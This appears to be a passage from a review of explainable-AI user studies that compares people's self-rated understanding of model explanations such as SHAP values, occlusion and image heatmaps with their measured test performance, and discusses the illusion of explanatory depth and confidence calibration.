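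Cheng and colleagues tested whether people could tell which attributes affect a decision and predict what would happen if those attributes changed, and also asked them to rate their own understanding. Interactive interfaces improved both test scores and ratings, while white-box interfaces improved only test scores. Trust in the algorithm was about the same with every interface.

So the bars taught people something about the model without making them feel that they understood it better. Seeing a chart of fifteen weighted attributes may have made people more aware of how complicated the model is. People using the interactive versions could change a test score and watch the decision change, which may have given them a more immediate sense of having worked something out. They also practised the task that the quiz tested, which may be one reason the interactive versions worked better. Alternatively,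 the bars may have raised self-rated understanding, but by too little to show up in the ratings.

Other researchers can easily overlook the distinction between ratings and test scores when they cite such results. The next study, on explanations of cancer risk, cites Cheng and colleagues as finding that white-box explanations did not increase understanding compared with black-box ones, which is true only of the ratings.

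### Text, charts and the choice of test

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension and Trust* (Rago, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP with occlusion, a simpler attribution method. Both methods use a healthy 40-year-old as the baseline patient. Occlusion resets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the predicted risk changes. SHAP averages this change over many combinations of the other features.

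For a simple sum such as the credit formula, the two methods give the same scores. For the cancer model, the scores differ greatly. One patient in the study had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Occlusion attributed 30.8 percentage points to her difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age and 22.1 to her indigestion. Her six largest scores add up to 108 points, more than three times her risk, because several features reinforce each other, so removing any one of them removes most of the risk.

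The participants were 99 members of the public and 69 medical students. All saw SHAP charts. Half also saw occlusion charts, and the other half saw occlusion scores as a list of sentences. For each explanation, they rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood it and then tried to choose the correct definition of its percentages from four options.

Members of the public gave the sentences an average rating of 6.6, compared with 5.7 for the SHAP charts and 5.6 for the occlusion charts. The medical students also rated the sentences higher than the SHAP charts (6.7 versus 6.2). On the definition test, neither method had a significant advantage in either group. This looks like another case of people feeling that they understand one explanation better when they don't.

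However, the definition test was probably too hard to show a difference. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that only the medical students given occlusion explanations did reliably better than the 25% expected from guessing. The options were also abstract. For SHAP, the correct option described a representative importance of the feature's value based on different configurations of the other features. Someone could read a chart well and still not recognize that description as correct.

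A second comprehension measure in the study gave different results. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers asked them to name the most important feature in each explanation. This is an ordinary reading question, and the results for members of the public varied considerably.

| Explanation | Correct, high-risk patients | Correct, low-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 80.8% | 45.5% |
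| Occlusion chart | 85.1% | 57.4% |
| Occlusion sentences | 88.5% | 90.3% |

People read the sentences much more accurately than the charts when the patient had a low risk, because all the charts used the same scale and the bars in those cases were short and hard to tell apart. The higher ratings for sentences were therefore justified on the test of what the explanation displays, since people could extract the information more easily. The ratings disagreed with the test of what the percentages mean.

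This fits the experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues, in which confidence ratings reflected how well people understood the stated information but not whether they read too much into it. Ratings may be more closely related to how easy an explanation is to read than to how well people understand its meaning and limits.

The study had no text version of SHAP, so it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the format. Rago and colleagues left out a text version because they saw no way to describe SHAP values in sentences both accurate and understandable. They suspect that the preference for occlusion was mainly a preference for text.

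### When ratings and performance match

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues found that ratings and performance agreed closely. They took photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes and hid all but the most important 5% of each image. In some versions, they selected the visible parts using one of two attribution methods, Grad-CAM or XRAI. In others, they used earlier participants' eye movements or the outlines participants had drawn around the parts they considered most relevant.

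In the second experiment, 24 people saw a label such as "windmill", followed by one of these fragments, and decided whether the two matched. Mismatched labels always came from a similar class, such as "lighthouse". In a third experiment, 32 people who had taken part in one of the first two rated from 1 to 10 how well each fragment depicted its class.

| Image type | Fragment chosen by | Errors | Rating |
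|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Eye movements | 4.0% | 9.4 |
| Objects | Drawing | 4.2% | 9.7 |
| Objects | Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.7 |
| Objects | XRAI | 7.5% | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | Eye movements | 6.2% | 7.0 |
| Indoor scenes | Drawing | 9.0% | 6.8 |
| Indoor scenes | Grad-CAM | 6.0% | 7.2 |
| Indoor scenes | XRAI | 16.2% | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | Eye movements | 12.9% | 7.2 |
| Landscapes | Drawing | 10.4% | 7.0 |
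| Landscapes | Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 7.0 |
| Landscapes | XRAI | 19.4% | 5.7 |

The ratings correctly rank XRAI above Grad-CAM for objects and below it for indoor scenes. For objects, Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a windmill or lighthouse and hid the top. In indoor scenes, XRAI tended to pick out chair seats or dark computer screens, which are hard to recognize out of context. Across the twelve rows, fragments with higher ratings generally caused fewer errors (correlation of about −.79).

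The ratings don't match the error rates perfectly. People made more errors with landscapes (14.4%) than with indoor scenes (9.4%) but rated the two about equally. They also took longer to respond to indoor scenes. The raters may have judged partly by how quickly they recognized a fragment, which isn't always a good sign that they recognized it correctly.

Several features of this study made agreement more likely. The raters judged 240 fragments one after another, so they could compare them, whereas Kares' participants saw only one kind of map. Many of the raters had also just used the same fragments in the task and may have remembered which were difficult. The averages in the table also remove most of the differences between people. Müller and colleagues compared types of fragment rather than individuals, so their results don't show whether the people who gave higher ratings also made fewer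 errors.

The most important difference is in what people had to judge. Someone who sees a fragment of a windmill beside the word "windmill" can check whether the fragment shows one. Someone who looks at a heatmap and says whether they understand the classifier has to judge how it behaves on other inputs, which aren't on the screen. Müller and colleagues tested whether people could recognize a scene from the parts that an attribution method selected, not whether they could predict the network's output or explain its errors. Their results show that ratings can be accurate when people can check the answer for themselves.

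### Comparing the two measures across studies

Cheng's study is one of the few in Rong and colleagues' survey that measured both subjective and objective understanding. The survey cites only two papers for its statement that perceived and actual understanding often do not agree.

The survey found positive effects on subjective understanding but mixed effects on objective understanding, and this contrast may also be partly due to how researchers measure each one. Researchers often measure subjective understanding with similar questions, such as whether a person understands the algorithm or its decision. The objective tests that Rong and colleagues list vary much more, from predicting an output to picking the input with the highest score. An explanation can help with one of these tasks and not another, which would produce mixed results even if people judged their own understanding perfectly.

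Counting results as positive or non-positive is also a problem because it treats a small effect that misses significance the same as no effect or a negative one. The white-box charts in Cheng's study would count as a success for objective understanding and a failure for subjective understanding, even if both had improved and only the test was sensitive enough to show it. A fairer comparison would express both effects in standard deviations, with their margins of error, and report the correlation between ratings and scores separately for each explanation.

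## Asking people to rate their understanding again after a test

The correlations that Baer and colleagues measured show whether people who rate their understanding higher also score higher. They can't show whether people in general rate themselves too highly, because a rating of 5 out of 7 and a score of 12 out of 20 have no common unit. Some researchers get around this by having people rate their understanding, then explain the thing or use what they know about it, and then rate their understanding again. If the second rating is lower, the first may have been too high.

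### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil introduced this procedure in 2002 with everyday devices such as zips and can openers. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the steps:

1. Participants learn to use a 7-point scale from examples of different levels of understanding.
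2. They rate how well they understand 48 items.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rate those again.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and rate again.
5. They read an expert's explanation, then rate how well they had understood the item before and how well they understand it now.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The effect was 0.49 standard deviations, according to a later calculation from two of their experiments. The drop was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't account for all of it.

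They proposed four causes. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They can name the parts of a device and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They find it hard to imagine what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't tell how much their own leaves out. They rarely practise explaining complex things, though they recall facts and follow procedures every day.

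### SHAP values in a loan table

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to feature attributions. Participants played private lenders and saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents.

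The software shaded a cell red if its SHAP value raised the predicted risk and blue if the value lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed the amount. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points from the starting value of 32%. Participants could also load other requests or enter an invented applicant to see the prediction.

A researcher supervised 40 participants by video call, and 107 crowd workers took part on their own. The crowd workers first studied the table without explanations. Everyone then explored the SHAP values, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model works, took a test, and saw their results next to the model's predictions and SHAP values. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. The results table shows the average ratings and, in brackets, the share of people who had lowered their rating since the previous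 stage.

| Stage just completed | Supervised | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Table without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Written explanation | 3.95 (48%) | 4.61 (25%) |
| Test | 4.10 (18%) | 4.63 (19%) |
| Test results | 3.73 (45%) | 3.64 (67%) |

From the SHAP stage to the end, the average rating fell by 0.87 points in the supervised group and 1.11 among the crowd workers. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, by about 0.6 standard deviations, close to the original effect. Taking the test didn't significantly lower ratings in either group. Most of the crowd workers revised their ratings only when they saw how they had done on the test.

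Chromik and colleagues think the crowd workers relied on quick, intuitive judgement and so didn't notice the gaps in their knowledge while writing. The crowd workers did spend less time writing, 6.7 minutes on average compared with 10.9 for the other group. But people may also be more modest while a researcher is watching, and the two groups came from different populations.

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges contained the model's predicted risk for an applicant. In the other two, they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give 1.87 correct answers on average. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66, so people had learned a little.

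### From single cases to general rules

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they tried to work out the whole model from explanations of single predictions. They began with the colours, scanning down a column for a rule that always held or reloading the table to look for patterns. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then found an applicant who didn't fit this rule.

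Participants used such outliers to guide much of their analysis. They copied an unusual applicant into the simulator and changed one value at a time, or compared two applicants to see what made the difference. All six realized that features interact, but they often misjudged how much this mattered, and some found it hard to decide when an outlier justified a general rule.

To remember what they had found, participants made up short summaries, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk. These summaries sometimes left out a feature that had contributed, such as gender. Some also assumed that a feature's effect always runs in one direction, so if two dependents lower the risk, one must lower it by less. When a case contradicted this, they called the AI illogical. When participants had to write their explanation, some worked from their summaries and the colours they remembered.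 This fits the first of Rozenblit and Keil's causes, since people were relying on a simplified memory of the table.

### Why the ratings fell

Chromik and colleagues conclude that participants overestimated their understanding. The low test scores make this plausible, but the scale and the test measured different things. The researchers told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, while a 7 meant understanding the effects of individual values and possible interactions. Choosing the right risk range requires understanding close to a 7. Someone who knows that the credit model weighs a missed payment more heavily than an extra thousand in income, but not by how much, can't tell whether Ana scores 46 or 52. That person could honestly give a 4 and still fail the test.

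The summary of results may also have made participants look worse than they were. It told them only how many of the eight requests they had predicted exactly "like the AI", although their answers were on average only a little over one range away from the right one. Crowd workers tended to lower their ratings even after getting five answers right, though someone guessing would get five or more right only about 2% of the time. They may have judged their scores as they would school exam marks, where 5 out of 8 is mediocre.

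The score on the eight questions was also probably a poor guide to who understood the model better. If all the questions were equally hard, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of at least 1.3 correct answers at these averages, but the actual standard deviations were 1.05 and 1.20. Unequal difficulty would lower the spread expected from luck, but probably not enough to make the score reliable for individuals. The size of the final drop in ratings still depended on the number of correct answers, so people were partly adjusting their ratings in response to luck.

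A test can lower people's ratings of their understanding even if they never learn their results. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) had students rate their understanding of 41 devices. Some first answered true-or-false questions about unrelated mechanisms, such as how scars heal, and weren't told whether they were right. They rated their understanding 4.84 on average, compared with 5.11 for students who had answered no questions. Zemla and Corral think the questions made people consider how a device works instead of what it is for. But the questions were also harder than those a third group answered about what things are for, so they may have lowered people's confidence instead. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that explaining one phenomenon can also expose people's illusion of understanding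 another.

Ratings may also fall because people misunderstood the first question. Someone rating their understanding of a zip may be thinking of how to use it, and learn only from the next task that the researcher meant how the teeth lock together. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students by asking some of them from the start about the physical and mechanical workings of a zip and an air pump. In that group, ratings fell less for the zip and did not fall for the pump. Zemla and Corral point out that participants in the original procedure had already seen a detailed example of a mechanical explanation, so the question should have been clear. If they still thought of function, they were misjudging their own knowledge, not just misunderstanding the question. Rozenblit and Keil also found a fall for natural phenomena such as tides, which have no function to confuse with the mechanism.

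### Controls that would separate the explanations

Chromik and colleagues had no control group. The crowd workers rated their understanding 4.33 before they saw any SHAP values, and their rating rose by only 0.42 after the SHAP stage. Some of that increase could have come from extra time with the table or from the simulator. Because most of their confidence came before the SHAP stage, people who never saw SHAP values might have lowered their ratings just as much after a test.

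| Possible reason for the fall | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Being asked repeatedly | Rate twice with an easy, unrelated task in between | Ratings fall anyway |
| Discouragement | Give a hard test on another subject, and show the results | Ratings of the model fall about as much |
| A change in the question's meaning | Show sample test questions before the first rating | The fall shrinks or disappears |
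| False confidence from SHAP values | Give the same test to people who saw the table without them | Ratings fall more in the SHAP group |
| A real correction | Give a second test with new questions | The later rating predicts the new score better than the first did |

Zemla and Corral suggest difficult maths problems for the second of these controls. The third is hard to interpret on its own, because people who see sample questions may try to answer them and discover gaps in their understanding. The last is the most useful for anyone who wants to use the ratings. If everyone's rating drops by one point after a test, the average may become more realistic, but the ranking of people stays the same.

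Studies also need to control for changes in the standard people use to judge their own understanding. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants gave the same rating of their understanding before and after seeing explanations of an AI system, but said in their own words that they had learned more. The explanations had shown them how much more there was to know, so they judged themselves by a higher standard. Xuan and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the Navigator experiment, where hearing about a chart's limits may have made the missing information more noticeable. Chromik's participants saw eight more explained cases just before their last rating, so they may have given their lowest rating when they knew more than before. Rozenblit and Keil's final step helps because people rate their earlier and current understanding separately.

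### Recent studies

No direct replication of Chromik's study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Perceived System Predictability* (Kang and colleagues, 2026), asked people to predict a system's behaviour and rate how predictable it was. Adding noise made people's predictions worse but didn't change their ratings. They rated the system as more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts that contained the same information. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the reason is an illusion of explanatory depth, because the inputs were sentences whose sentiment participants could judge for themselves. The unchanged ratings show that people didn't notice their predictions getting worse, but not whether they would lower their ratings if they found out.

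Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, reports that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion, measured as the gap between how well people think they can explain something and how they later rate their explanation. This finding supports a general concern about fluent explanations, but it doesn't show how people respond to SHAP values or heatmaps.

### Confidence in each answer

Researchers can measure overestimation more directly by asking people how likely each of their answers is to be right. Confidence and accuracy are then both percentages. People are well calibrated if, for example, they correctly answer 70% of the questions on which they state 70% confidence. Learners are often miscalibrated about their own learning, according to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019).

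A simple check is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when people are overconfident. A second check is whether they are more confident when right than when wrong. Suppose three readers each predict five of the lender's decisions, approve or reject, and each gets three right.

| Reader | Confidence in the three right answers | Confidence in the two wrong answers | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Mean when right minus mean when wrong |
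|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 90%, 90%, 90% | 65%, 65% | 80 − 60 = +20 | 90 − 65 = +25 |
| Hugo | 80%, 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 80 − 60 = +20 | 80 − 80 = 0 |
| Iris | 60%, 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 60 − 60 = 0 | 60 − 60 = 0 |

Iris is the only one who isn't overconfident, but you can't tell from her confidence which of her answers are wrong. Gina is as overconfident as Hugo, but a colleague could catch both of her mistakes by double-checking only the answers Gina was least sure of.

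An overall rating can't show this difference. Gina and Hugo might both rate their understanding 5 out of 7, and both might lower it to 4 after learning they got two answers wrong. Asking for confidence in each answer also helps separate knowledge from temperament. If Gina were more timid and stated 10 points less confidence in every answer, her overconfidence would shrink to 10 points, but the gap between her confidence in right and wrong answers would still be 25 points.

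Chromik and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each prediction from 1 (very unconfident) to 5 (very confident). The crowd workers were more confident on average than the supervised group, although their predictions were less accurate. The ratings don't correspond to percentages, so they can't show how overconfident either group was. They could still show whether people were more confident when they were right, but the paper reports only the average confidence and accuracy for each question.

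Shitole and colleagues did make this comparison, and their students who had heatmaps were like Hugo. In the study by Xuan, Small and colleagues, confidence was a useful guide only on questions about stated information. A single overall rating would not have shown this.

These measures need more than a few questions. With fewer than three right answers per person, as in Chromik's study, the difference between a person's confidence when right and when wrong is mostly noise, though researchers can average these differences across the group. Overconfidence also depends on which questions the researcher chooses. Someone who is 70% confident on every question is overconfident by 40 points on questions they get right 30% of the time, and underconfident by 20 points on questions they get right 90% of the time. To compare how overconfident two explanations leave people, researchers should therefore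 use the same questions for both and report accuracy alongside overconfidence.
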